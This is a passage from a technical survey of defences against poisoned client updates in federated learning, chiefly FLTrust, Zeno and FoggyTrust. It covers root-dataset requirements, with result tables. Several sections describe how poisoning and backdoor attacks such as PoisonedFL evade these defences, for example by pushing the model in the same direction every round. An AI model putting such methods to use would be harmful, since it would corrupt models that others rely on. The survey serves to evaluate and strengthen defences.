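Zeno++ therefore tests the direction of an update, much as FLTrust does, although it grew out of a loss-based method. It accepts or rejects each update instead of giving it a weight. In the example above, with $\epsilon = 0$, the threshold would be 0.1 and G would pass. The approximation predicts that G lowers the loss by 7, but G actually raises it by 5.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, G would lower the loss from 12.5 to 11.9, so the approximation is much safer when steps are small.

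With the settings used in the experiments ($\gamma = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.002$, $\epsilon = 0.1$), the threshold is $0.02 - 0.1/\lVert v \rVert^2$. When $v$ is shorter than about 0.31, the threshold falls below −1 and every update passes, even a complete reversal of $v$. Each such update would do little damage because it is as short as $v$, but an attacker could repeat it.

The tests again used CIFAR-10, with ten clients and IID data. The server held 2,500 validation images, and malicious clients sent their true gradient multiplied by −10. With four attackers, training with Zeno++ was slightly slower than undefended training without an attack. With eight, it still made reasonable progress, while undefended training failed. However, Zeno++ rejected about half of the honest updates. Kardam, the only earlier defence for this setting, rejected about 99%. This attack is close to the easiest possible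 for Zeno++ to stop, because rescaling removes the factor of 10 and the reversed direction fails the cosine test.

When the loss is not convex, the convergence theorem for Zeno++ guarantees that the average squared gradient shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ accepted updates if $\gamma$ shrinks like $1/T$ and $\rho$ is at least a constant times $\sqrt{\gamma}$. But a cosine cannot exceed 1, so an update can pass only if $\rho \le \gamma(1 + \epsilon/\lVert v \rVert^2)$. When $\gamma$ is small enough, no $\rho$ meets both bounds, and the server rejects every update. Adjusting the constants to let updates through removes the guaranteed rate.

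### Rejecting updates that do harm

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) introduced the attacks on Krum and the trimmed mean that were later used to test FLTrust. It also tested two defences, both of which need a validation set and an upper limit $c$ on the number of malicious clients.

In error-rate-based rejection (ERR), the server runs its aggregation rule with and without each client's update and compares the error rates of the two resulting models on the validation set. It removes the $c$ updates that raise the error most, then aggregates the rest. Loss-function-based rejection (LFR) does the same with the loss. A combined version removes every update that either test would remove.

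They tested these on MNIST with a logistic regression model, 100 clients (20 of them malicious) and 100 validation images. The attacker saw only its own clients. Without an attack, the error rate was 0.14 for Krum, 0.12 for the trimmed mean and 0.13 for the median, and rejection did not change these rates. The table gives error rates under attack.

| Rule | Attack built for | No rejection | ERR | LFR | Both tests |
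|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Krum | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Krum | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median | Krum | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

LFR completely countered the attack on the trimmed mean, but the attack on Krum still did severe damage. In several cases, results were worse with rejection than without it, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the removal of honest updates.

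The weakness probably comes from judging each update by its effect on the aggregate. Krum returns a single update, so leaving out any other one usually changes nothing. If Krum has selected a malicious update, leaving it out may lead Krum to select a near-copy from a colluding client, and the measured impact is again close to zero. ERR has a further problem because the error rate on 100 images changes in steps of 0.01, and one client in 100 will rarely change even one prediction.

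FLTrust avoids both problems by comparing each update with the server's own, so colluders cannot protect one another's updates. It also limits the length of the updates it keeps. Cao and colleagues cite these results as evidence against using the root dataset for rejection, but they did not compare the two approaches directly. The indirect evidence favours FLTrust. Its error on IID MNIST stayed at 0.04 under both attacks even though the attacker saw everything, but those tests used a neural network instead of logistic regression.

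A server can also reject updates based on how accurately a neural network reconstructs them, rather than on their loss or direction. The survey *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes a defence that passes each update through a pre-trained autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder reconstructs ordinary updates closely but abnormal ones poorly.

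### A separate reference for each group

A single root dataset may represent some clients poorly. *FoggyTrust* divides the clients into groups with similar data and gives each group an intermediate server, called a fog node, with its own root dataset. Each fog node runs FLTrust on its group and passes the result to the central server, which combines the groups' updates without further trust scores. The central server can use FedAvg or a rule designed for non-IID data, such as SCAFFOLD, which adds correction terms to stop local training from drifting towards each group's own optimum.

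In the main tests, 100 clients formed ten groups of ten. Half of each client's data came from one class, which was the same for everyone in its group. Twenty clients were malicious. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust with FedAvg | FoggyTrust with SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 0.540 | 0.550 |
| Label flipping | 0.528 | 0.500 | 0.514 |
| Built for Krum | 0.321 | 0.484 | 0.492 |
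| Built for the trimmed mean | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.523 |
| Scaled backdoor | 0.504 | 0.521 | 0.556 |

The gains of 16 to 20 percentage points under the two crafted attacks are large, but the baseline is weak. Without an attack, FLTrust reached an accuracy of only 0.533 here, compared with 0.82 in its original experiments. *FoggyTrust* attributes this gap to undisclosed differences in set-up. The same two attacks barely affected FLTrust in the original experiments. On Fashion-MNIST, FoggyTrust gained 1.4 points under the attack built for Krum but lost 1.6 under the one built for the trimmed mean.

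FoggyTrust also had ten times as much clean data as FLTrust, because every group received 100 root examples. With only 100 examples divided among the ten groups, its accuracy on MNIST without an attack fell from 0.963 to 0.788, while FLTrust reached 0.952 with the same total. This suggests that grouping is worthwhile only if the operator can collect a good root dataset for every group.

Under label flipping, FoggyTrust did slightly worse than FLTrust on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The team attributes this to wrong labels producing plausible updates that agree with one another, and to a group of ten leaving less room for error than a pool of 100. If the 20 attackers were spread at random, about one group in nine would contain four or more of them, and the central server has no trust score with which to discount that group. But the groups were just as small under the crafted attacks, where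 FoggyTrust did much better. A simpler explanation may be that FLTrust had lost only half a point to label flipping on CIFAR-10, so there was almost nothing to recover. The team did not vary the group size, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

Another experiment used wildlife photographs from three African regions, with one group of ten clients per region. The attack built for the trimmed mean cut FLTrust's accuracy from 0.638 to 0.430, but FoggyTrust's only from 0.646 to 0.603. FedAvg, which has no defence, was more accurate than both, with and without an attack. Photographs from one region still vary a lot with weather, light and camera position, so even a local root dataset may be a poor guide.

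### Loss or direction?

For small steps, loss-based and cosine scores are closely related. If $g_0$ is a gradient step on the server's data, the fall in loss is approximately proportional to the dot product $g_0 \cdot g_i$. The cosine also divides by the lengths of both updates, which makes it more sensitive to movement perpendicular to $g_0$. If $g_0 = (2, 0)$, the updates (3, 0) and (3, 4) both have a dot product of 6 with it, so to first order they lower the loss equally, but their cosines are 1 and 0.6. The extra 4 affects a loss-based score only through curvature or a size penalty.

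Curvature sometimes matters, as with G, whose sideways movement raised the loss at the actual step size. Loss-based scores detect this increase, which cosine scores miss, but they take more computation because the server has to run a separate model for each client.

| Method | What it measures | Extra server work per round | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | Angle to the server update | One short training run, one dot product per client | Sideways movement that keeps a positive cosine |
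| Zeno | Fall in loss, minus a size penalty | Loss of one candidate model per client | Harm that does not show on clean data |
| Zeno++ | Angle to a reference that may be out of date | One dot product per update, an occasional gradient | Anything just above the threshold, which then counts in full |
| ERR and LFR | Effect on the aggregate's error or loss | One extra aggregation and evaluation per client | Colluders who can replace one another |
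| FoggyTrust | Angle to the group's server update | FLTrust's work in every group | A group with many attackers |

With 100 clients, Zeno needs about 400 evaluations per round with its batch of four images. LFR with 100 validation images needs about 10,000 and also runs the aggregation rule 101 times. FLTrust trains on a single batch of 32 or 64 examples.

Backdoors are the clearest weakness of loss-based scoring, because clean validation data may not reveal them. The score could even favour the attacker, since the scaled backdoor slightly improved FedAvg's accuracy on ordinary MNIST images. Cao and colleagues suspect that the attackers' extra training images helped the model to generalise. CFFL, a reputation system that starts from accuracy on a validation set, would have the same weakness. Zeno's penalty should stop an attacker who multiplies an update by 100, since the penalty grows 10,000-fold.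 A patient attacker who does not scale the update could pass, and the update would then count as much as any honest client's. Xie and colleagues did not test Zeno against backdoors, and Fang and colleagues limited their work to untargeted attacks.

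## What must the root dataset contain, and what if it is biased or missing?

All the methods described so far judge clients against a clean root dataset, which someone has to collect. This dataset must be free of tampering and large enough to give a steady server update. It must also cover every class and user group the model should serve, and its examples must resemble the clients' own. A dataset can easily meet some of these requirements and fail another. For example, a thousand digits typed in a computer font are plentiful, clean and balanced, but they are a poor sample if the clients' digits are handwritten.

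### How many examples are enough?

Cao and colleagues tested root datasets of 50 to 500 examples, sampled at random from the overall data, on non-IID MNIST. With 100 examples, FLTrust's error under attack was close to that of unattacked FedAvg, and the backdoor almost never worked. Larger root datasets helped only slightly. This may be because the server computes each update from a batch of 32 images, so a larger root dataset does not make each update less noisy.

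The experiments did not vary the root dataset's size on the other datasets, although 100 examples worked there too. All of these tasks have between six and ten classes, so 100 examples means at least ten per class. A task with 1,000 classes would need 10,000 examples to keep ten per class.

Later work often uses larger root datasets. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses 3,000 examples by default and calls this consistent with FLTrust, although it is 30 times FLTrust's default.

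### What happens when one class dominates?

Cao and colleagues also tested biased root datasets. They kept the size at 100 examples but took a growing share from one class and spread the rest evenly over the others. The table gives FLTrust's error rates on CIFAR-10, where a 10% share is balanced.

| Attack | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
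| Label flipping | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Built for Krum | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Built for the trimmed mean | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Built for FLTrust (adaptive) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At a share of 80%, the model trained on CIFAR-10 did no better than guessing, even when every client was honest. On the other datasets, the error without an attack was at most 0.16 at that share.

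As the root dataset becomes more biased, robustness usually fails before accuracy does. With a share of 60%, the adaptive attack raised the error from 0.15 to 0.90 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.89 on CH-MNIST, the tissue images. An operator who tested such a system with only honest clients would see a slightly less accurate model and have no reason to suspect that it was defenceless. At a share of 40%, the adaptive attack added at most 0.07 more error than it did with balanced root data on any of the six datasets. *XFED* (2026) repeated the test on another dataset, Purchase, and also found that bias lowers accuracy and makes attacks more effective.

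The cause is that honest updates no longer agree with the server update. This is easiest to see in the last layer of a classifier, which has one adjustable offset $b_c$ for each class. With the usual training loss, one step changes each offset by

$$\Delta b_c = \eta\,(q_c - \bar p_c)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $q_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the training data and $\bar p_c$ is the average probability that the model gives to that class. Suppose an untrained model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. With 80% of its root data from class 1, the server raises the offset of class 1 by $0.70\,\eta$ and lowers each of the others by about $0.078\,\eta$. An honest client with half of its data from class 5 raises the offset of class 5 by $0.40\,\eta$ and lowers each of the others by about $0.044\,\eta$. The cosine between these two sets of changes is −0.11. In the non-IID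 split, nine of the ten groups of clients would disagree with the server in this way, and only the group that holds mostly class 1 would agree.

The cosine for the offsets is −0.11 whenever class 1 is over-represented, however slightly. But the server's change to the offsets grows with the over-representation. It is seven times as long when class 1's share of the root data is 80% as when it is 20%, so the disagreement counts for more in the overall trust score. With perfectly balanced root data, the offsets would not change, and the score would depend on the other parameters.

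The server also pulls the model towards its own bias, because the aggregate in FLTrust never points away from the server update. When every root image was of the digit 1, three attacks on non-IID MNIST produced an error of 0.89, which is what a model would get by answering "1" to every test image. Without an attacker, the error with this root dataset was 0.80 on non-IID data but 0.34 on IID data, where no honest client's data lean away from class 1. Under attack, the error can instead be higher on IID data. When 60% of the root images were 1s, the attack built for Krum raised the error to 0.89 on IID MNIST and to 0.12 on non-IID MNIST. Cao and colleagues do not explain this difference. It would be unwise to treat 40%, or any other share, as a safe limit for a new task.

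The test also confounds imbalance with scarcity. With 80 of 100 examples from one class, only about two are left for each of the other nine, so scarcity may cause some of the damage. If every class is present, the operator could draw balanced batches from the root dataset, which would remove the imbalance but not the scarcity. No such resampling helps when a class is absent.

Even the most biased root datasets in these experiments came from the same pool of images as the clients' data. The experiments therefore tested the effect of class coverage, but not of root data that look different from the clients' data. They also did not test a root dataset that is balanced by class but leaves out a minority of users, whose honest updates might then score poorly.

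### Poisoned and outdated root data

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may not withstand a poisoned root dataset, which they say could result from the operator collecting the data from the internet or an insider tampering with them. They respond that the dataset is small enough for the operator's own staff to create and label by hand. They did not test how many bad examples FLTrust can tolerate.

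A successful attack on the root dataset would take much less effort than one through the clients. On non-IID MNIST, FLTrust withstood attacks with 90% of clients malicious, but an insider would only have to edit a file of 100 images. If the insider flipped the root labels as label-flipping clients do, the server update would resemble those clients' updates, and the trust scores would favour them over honest clients. A few images with a trigger would be harder to notice. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's fine-tuning experiments, malicious clients put a trigger on a fifth of their sketches, and their updates still agreed with the clean server update, though less than honest ones did. If the root dataset had the same share of triggers, the server update would probably still agree with most honest clients' updates, so the scores would give little warning.

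Vetting can help. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* draws its root data from a vetted pool, after removing duplicates and outliers. However, removing outliers may also remove the only examples of an unusual but legitimate group.

A clean root dataset can also go out of date. When phone keyboard users pick up new names and slang, their honest updates teach the model words that the root dataset does not contain, and the server would count this as disagreement. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Perifanis and Pavlidis changed the clients' data during training, so their results do not show how quickly the scores would deteriorate. The operator can refresh the root dataset, but must then check the new data for poisoning as carefully as the old.

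### Who can supply clean data?

Staff and hired workers are the simplest source of root data. Cao and colleagues point out that Google had its employees type on Gboard to create such a dataset for next-word prediction, and that an operator could hire people to label digits. Labelling a hundred tissue images would require a pathologist, but the expense would still be modest. Similarity is the harder requirement to meet with staff, because employees of a technology company may not write like the general public.

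*Bant* objects that gathering user data on the server undermines the privacy that federated learning is supposed to provide. This objection does not apply to data that employees create for the root dataset. But users' own data would be the most representative, so the operator has to weigh representativeness against privacy.

An outside auditor could hold the root dataset instead. *FL-OA* (2026) describes an earlier system, FL-Auditor, in which the server works with a third party that owns the dataset. The operator then has to trust the auditor, and *FL-OA* notes that the auditor's data will still differ from the data on the devices.

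Many operators already have suitable data from an earlier stage of training. It is now common to train a model centrally first and use federated learning only to adapt it to private data, so the operator can keep some of the original examples. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested this in their fine-tuning experiments. Central training on 40,000 sketches in ten classes had brought the model to an accuracy of 97.5%, and the root dataset held 100 sketches per class. The ten clients had between 1,015 and 1,890 sketches each, chosen from those on which the central model did worst.

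Malicious clients either relabelled all their circles as doughnuts or added the trigger to 20% of their training sketches. The table gives the percentage of test images on which each attack succeeded after 50 rounds.

| Malicious clients | Share of all circles relabelled | Relabelling, FedAvg | Relabelling, FLTrust | Backdoor, FedAvg | Backdoor, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
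| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6 | 0.8 | 21.9 | 1.8 |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 31.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8 | 97.8 | 54.7 | 50.2 |

Relabelling did no damage with five malicious clients but some with three, because those three happened to hold most of the circles. In non-IID data, which data the attackers hold can matter more than how many attackers there are. The evidence that FLTrust defends against relabelling comes from a single setting, because in the others either relabelling did no damage or no honest clients were left.

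The evidence that FLTrust works against the backdoor is better, but the test conditions were favourable. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each configuration once, and their attackers did not enlarge their updates or try to evade FLTrust. The root data came from the same source as the test images, which Perifanis and Pavlidis say favours the defence. They expect trust scores to be noisier when the root data differ from the clients' data.

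With FLTrust, accuracy on ordinary sketches stayed at about 97.5% as long as some clients were honest, but the model already had that accuracy before the clients joined. The federated stage was meant to teach it the clients' difficult sketches, on which plain FedAvg without attackers improved training accuracy from 90.3% to 91.5%. Perifanis and Pavlidis do not report FLTrust's training accuracy on these difficult sketches. A root dataset from the earlier stage might protect what the model already knows but give less weight to clients whose data could teach it something new.

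### Generated data and public data

Operators without real root data can generate some. *Federated Learning Client Pruning for Noisy Labels* (2024) uses a validation dataset on the server to find and remove clients whose data contain many wrong labels. Replacing the real validation images with ones from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, lowered performance by at most 0.58 percentage points on IID data and 0.65 on non-IID data. These losses are small, but the method is designed for careless labelling, not attackers. The operator also has to trust the generator, which might be less reliable for tissue samples, or any subject that is rare in its training data, than for cats and lorries.

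For data in tables, such as credit records, *GuardFed* (2025) uses a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that describes the distribution of each column separately from the relationships between columns. The server needs some clean, real records to fit the model, and can then sample as many artificial records as it needs. If a group of people is missing from the real records, it will also be missing from the artificial ones.

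Another option is a public dataset on a similar subject. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) deliberately used poor substitutes. For a task with 45 classes of handwritten characters, the server had 900 computer-generated images in a cursive font, 20 per class. For CIFAR-10, it had 900 photographs from STL-10, which lacks CIFAR-10's frog class.

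Their server uses these data twice in each round. It first discards some of the clients' updates, either those with a negative cosine to its own direction or a fixed fraction with the lowest scores on a measure similar to Zeno's. It then takes the geometric median of the remaining updates (the point with the smallest total distance to them), limits its length, and trains the resulting model for a few more steps on the server's own data. FLTrust uses the root data only to judge and rescale the clients' updates.

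Mai and colleagues report significant gains in accuracy, in some cases with more than half of the clients malicious. The attackers they tested reversed their updates or shifted their labels by one class, but did not exploit weaknesses in the server's data. The missing frogs would be an obvious weakness to exploit. By the formula for the offsets, every server step on data without frogs makes the model less likely to predict "frog", so the server's own training would help an attacker who wanted to erase that class. Mai and colleagues limit how much the model learns from the server's data, which should reduce this effect.

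Such poor data can work even though FLTrust did badly with biased root data. *KeTS* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, claims that FLTrust is vulnerable on highly non-IID data because the root dataset differs so much from individual clients' data. Mai and colleagues argue that server data can help as long as they differ less from the honest clients' combined data than the clients' datasets differ from one another. Both claims could be right, because a server that scores clients one by one needs data that resemble each client's, while a server that trains on its own data needs only a rough match to the average. The loose filter also helps, because it treats an honest client with a low positive cosine the same as any other.

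### Using the clients themselves as the reference

Some recent methods need no outside data. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the server constructs artificial data from the training process. In the early rounds, it sorts the clients' models into clusters, averages the largest cluster and records the resulting global model. It then searches for artificial examples that would train a network in much the same way as the clients' real data did. From then on, it judges each client's model by its loss on these examples.

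This method, called SafeFL, reportedly detected malicious clients better than existing methods in tests on five datasets against eleven attacks. But it relies on the largest cluster in the early rounds being honest, which is close to the assumption that FLTrust was designed to avoid. Suppose 80 honest clients fall into ten clusters of eight because their data differ, and 20 colluders send nearly identical models. The colluders then form the largest cluster, and the server builds its reference from their models. One version also accepts only clients whose loss is below the median. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, it would flag at least 30 honest clients in every round.

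*GShield* (2025) uses an initial training phase instead of a clean dataset. The operator has to trust this phase, during which the server learns what ordinary updates look like. The server later rejects updates that do not fit. This could work if a known group of partners starts the training and strangers join afterwards. An attacker who is present from the beginning could influence what the server learns to treat as ordinary, and the server could reject updates from an honest client who joins later with unusual data.

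In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025), the server creates artificial updates rather than artificial data. It adds them to the clients' updates to make the whole set more uniform, then applies the median or the trimmed mean. Without data of its own, the server can only derive the artificial updates from what the clients sent. These updates may help the older rules cope with non-IID data, but they are not independent evidence of which clients are honest.

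An operator who can trust only one client has a stronger option, which is to train a model specifically for that client. *Federated Learning Can Find Friends That Are Advantageous* (2024) describes a method that gives more weight to other clients whose updates help this target client. In its experiments on images and text, using the target's own training data instead of separate validation data made almost no difference. In theory, training converges even if every other client is malicious. However, the resulting model may not suit clients whose data differ from the target's. That would be acceptable for a hospital that wants a model for its own patients, but not for a company that needs a keyboard model for millions of users.

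## Do these defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

The evidence on FLTrust conflicts. Its designers attacked it with full knowledge of the system and did little damage. A later attack that used no knowledge of the defence brought its models close to random guessing, but when another team repeated that attack, FLTrust lost only a few points of accuracy. There is even less evidence on Zeno and FoggyTrust, because the tests described earlier included no attack designed against them.

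### What the attacker can still control

Because of rescaling and clipping, an attacker who knows FLTrust's rule can choose only the direction of its update, which must lie within 90 degrees of the server update $g_0$.

Cao and colleagues describe the attacker's aim in one round as

$$\max \; s \cdot (g - g')$$

Here $g$ is the aggregate without an attack and $g'$ the aggregate with one. The vector $s$ has one entry per parameter, which is +1 if $g$ increases that parameter and −1 if $g$ decreases it. As in the older attacks on Krum and the trimmed mean, the attacker wants to push the model in the opposite direction from the honest clients.

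The positive score and the fixed length limit how far one malicious client can push the model sideways, as client D did in the earlier example. The size of its push at right angles to $g_0$ is

$$\lVert g_0 \rVert \, \frac{TS_i \sqrt{1 - TS_i^2}}{\sum_j TS_j}$$

The client does no harm if its update points exactly along $g_0$, because the square root is then zero, and it has no influence if its update is at a right angle to $g_0$, because its score is then zero. Any damage comes from the directions in between, and its size also depends on the honest clients' scores, which make up the rest of the sum. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's experiments, honest clients' scores averaged about 0.4, so an attacker who knew $g_0$ could outscore the average honest client with an update that still pointed well away from $g_0$.

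### The designers' own test

Cao and colleagues let their attacker see everything, including the server update and every honest client's update in every round. The error rates below are for 20% malicious clients. The last column gives the largest share of malicious clients at which FLTrust's error stayed similar to FedAvg's error without an attack.

| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, adaptive attack | Malicious share tolerated |
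|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | over 60% |
| MNIST, non-IID | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | over 40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | up to 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | up to 60% |
| HAR | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | up to 40% |
| CH-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | over 40% |

These are good results, but the attack may have been weak. It starts from the updates of the attack built for the trimmed mean and then searches for better ones. On all six datasets, it caused the same error as the trimmed-mean attack, to two decimal places. Either FLTrust leaves little room for a stronger attack, or the search was poor at finding one.

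The attack's settings suggest a poor search. The attack changes a malicious update at random, checks whether the damage increases, and adjusts the update accordingly, repeating this 100 times per client. For a network with about 270,000 parameters, such as the one used for CIFAR-10, each random change is about 1.8 times as long as the update itself, so it reveals little about which small adjustments would help. Cao and colleagues state that the search converges with these settings, and it did sometimes improve on its starting point. With 60% bias in the Fashion-MNIST root data, the adaptive attack ruined the model, while its starting point raised the error only to 0.21.

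The paper is also inconsistent about the share of malicious clients FLTrust can tolerate. In discussing non-IID MNIST, Cao and colleagues claim that it withstands up to 90% under both the adaptive attack and the older ones. Their later summary of all six datasets gives "over 40%" for the same data, and the abstract mentions 40% to 60%. "Over 40%" doesn't strictly contradict 90%, but the lower figure is safer to quote. They also don't define how close two error rates must be to count as similar, so another reader could derive different limits from the same curves.

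Fang and Gong, two of FLTrust's four designers, later helped create one of the stronger attacks that their paper had left to future work.

### Pushing the same way in every round

The adaptive attack above recalculates its aim each round, so it can undo in one round what it achieved in the last. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, argue that this is why earlier attacks look weak against defended systems. (This is a different Xie from the one who worked on Zeno.) On MNIST, with the trimmed mean as the defence, they measured the share of parameters that malicious updates pushed in the opposite direction from the round before. Random directions would give a share of half. For the attack built for the trimmed mean, the share was about 10% in roughly the first 1,000 rounds, when the attack was doing real damage, and more than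 40% in roughly the last 1,500, when the model recovered.

An attacker can move a model much further by pushing it in the same direction every round than by choosing a random direction each time. If each round shifts the model sideways by one small step of fixed length, 6,000 rounds in one direction shift it 6,000 steps. With random directions, it typically ends up only about 77 steps from where it started, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Even if a defence made each step ten times smaller, the consistent attacker would still shift the model by the equivalent of 600 original steps.

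The PoisonedFL attack chooses one random direction and has every malicious client push the global model that way throughout training. A trained model becomes useless if it moves far enough in a random direction, so the attacker doesn't need to know which parameters matter. The attacker sees only the global models that the server sends to every client, and uses them to judge whether its earlier pushes moved the model. It knows nothing about the honest clients' data or updates, the root dataset, or which defence is running. PoisonedFL is therefore not an adaptive attack on FLTrust by the usual definition, which makes the outcome more worrying.

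The tests had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, and the server selected a tenth of all clients in each round. The root dataset was a uniform random sample of 100 examples, or 200 for Purchase, a dataset of shopping records with 100 classes. The table gives FLTrust's error rates in per cent. "Strongest earlier attack" is the highest error rate under any of seven earlier attacks. The attacks that produced these highest rates had access to every genuine client's update.

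| Dataset | No attack | Strongest earlier attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.4 | 12.6 | 88.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16.7 | 21.3 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.8 | 46.5 | 88.8 |
| Purchase | 21.5 | 65.2 | 67.3 |

Random guessing would give an error of 90% on the three image datasets, which have ten classes each. Six different random directions on CIFAR-10 all produced errors between 88% and 90%, so the result does not depend on a lucky direction. Xie and colleagues report that 60 fake clients, rather than 240, were enough on CIFAR-10 to break every defence they tested except Multi-Krum (a version of Krum that averages several selected updates) and FLAME, which groups similar models and discards suspicious groups.

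Purchase is different because FLTrust already performed poorly there. Its error without an attack was 21.5%, compared with 8.7% for FedAvg, and an earlier attack did almost as much damage as PoisonedFL. The server had 200 root examples for 100 classes, or about two per class, so its update was probably a poor guide even without an attack.

Xie and colleagues also recorded the trust scores on Purchase as shares of each round's total. Fake clients averaged 0.008 and honest ones 0.007, so FLTrust gave the attackers about as much weight as they would have had if all clients counted equally. The fake clients' scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.010. Since a score can't be negative, a spread that large means the fake clients scored close to zero in many rounds and well above the honest clients in others.

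Clipping at zero may help an attacker who uses fake clients to push the model in a fixed direction. FLTrust ignores their updates in rounds where that direction disagrees with $g_0$, but it keeps no record of these rejections, so they don't reduce the clients' influence in later rounds where the direction agrees. The fake updates that FLTrust accepts therefore all push the model the same way. On Purchase, the model ended up almost nine times as far from its starting point as under any other attack, and every parameter had moved in the direction the attacker chose.

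The limit on length may also weaken as the attack succeeds, because $g_0$ usually grows when a damaged model no longer fits the root data, which allows larger steps. Neither explanation has been tested separately. Both are compatible with FLTrust's guarantee that the aggregate always has a positive component along $g_0$, because the model can move a little in that direction and much further perpendicular to it.

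A server could check for this consistency. Xie and colleagues tried a detector that counts how often each client's update changes sign, and it identified the fake clients accurately. But once the fake clients randomly changed a small part of their updates, detection fell to zero and the attack still worked. An existing detector, FLDetector, did worse because it flags inconsistent clients and so missed all the fake ones. A client's history only helps if it records something the attacker can't easily imitate, and reputation systems have the same limitation.

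### Attackers who do not coordinate

The fake clients in PoisonedFL share one direction, but *XFED* does not assume this. Its malicious clients are genuine devices infected with the same malware, and they never communicate with one another. Each one has access to its own data, its own training code and the global models it has received. It trains normally, then shifts the result in a harmful direction by a distance it estimates from how much recent global models have changed.

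The tests covered six datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, HAR, Purchase and EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits), mostly with 20% of clients malicious. Several defences failed, including FLAME, which lost 79 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST, and SignGuard, which filters updates by their pattern of signs and lost 81. FLTrust lost 7.4 points on MNIST and at most 8.8 on any dataset. It was the most consistent defence across all the attacks in the study, including when 30% of clients were malicious, and *XFED* recommends it wherever the operator can collect a small trusted dataset.

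It is fair, if generous, to say that FLTrust withstood these attacks. It lost at most 12.3 points across all the attacks in the main experiments. On HAR, it lost 10.1 points and made more than three times as many mistakes under an older attack called "A little is enough", which keeps malicious updates within the normal spread of honest ones. The study included no attack designed against FLTrust, so it shows that FLTrust handles general-purpose attacks well, but not that it can resist an attacker who has studied it.

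The table gives *XFED*'s figures for biased root data on Purchase, with 20% of clients malicious. The bias is the share of root examples from one class.

| Bias | Accuracy, no attack | Points lost under attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.9 | 8.8 | 65.1 |
| 0.3 | 71.5 | 10.0 | 61.6 |
| 0.5 | 68.5 | 10.3 | 58.3 |
| 0.7 | 61.9 | 14.8 | 47.1 |
| 0.9 | 60.2 | 17.1 | 43.1 |

The decline is steady, unlike the sudden collapse that Cao and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10. *XFED* treats 0.1 as the balanced setting, which is correct for ten classes, but Purchase has 100. If one class supplied a tenth of the root data, it had ten times its balanced share. A balanced root dataset might have given a somewhat better result than the one in the first row.

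### Two results that do not fit together

*XFED* also tested PoisonedFL against FLTrust and found that the attack lowered accuracy by at most 7.2 points. The original PoisonedFL paper reported a drop of 85 points on MNIST, but the two set-ups differed in several ways.

| | Cao and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | *XFED* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sees | Everything | Global models only | Own client and global models |
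| Malicious share of all clients | 20% in most tests | 17% | 20% in most tests |
| Clients taking part per round | 30 to 100 | About 144 | 30 to 200, or 500 of 50,000 |
| Rounds | 1,000 to 2,500 | 6,000 to 10,000 | 250 to 1,000 |
| Root examples | 100 | 100 or 200 | 100 |
| Strongest effect of the new attack on FLTrust | 3 points | 85 points | 9 points |

*XFED* suggests that PoisonedFL is sensitive to its settings and doesn't generalise to cross-silo systems, in which a modest number of organisations all take part in every round. That may be part of the explanation, but PoisonedFL also had little effect on FLTrust in *XFED*'s cross-device tests, where the server samples from a large population of devices. FLTrust lost 2.0 points with 50,000 clients on EMNIST and 3.6 points with 10,000 clients on Purchase.

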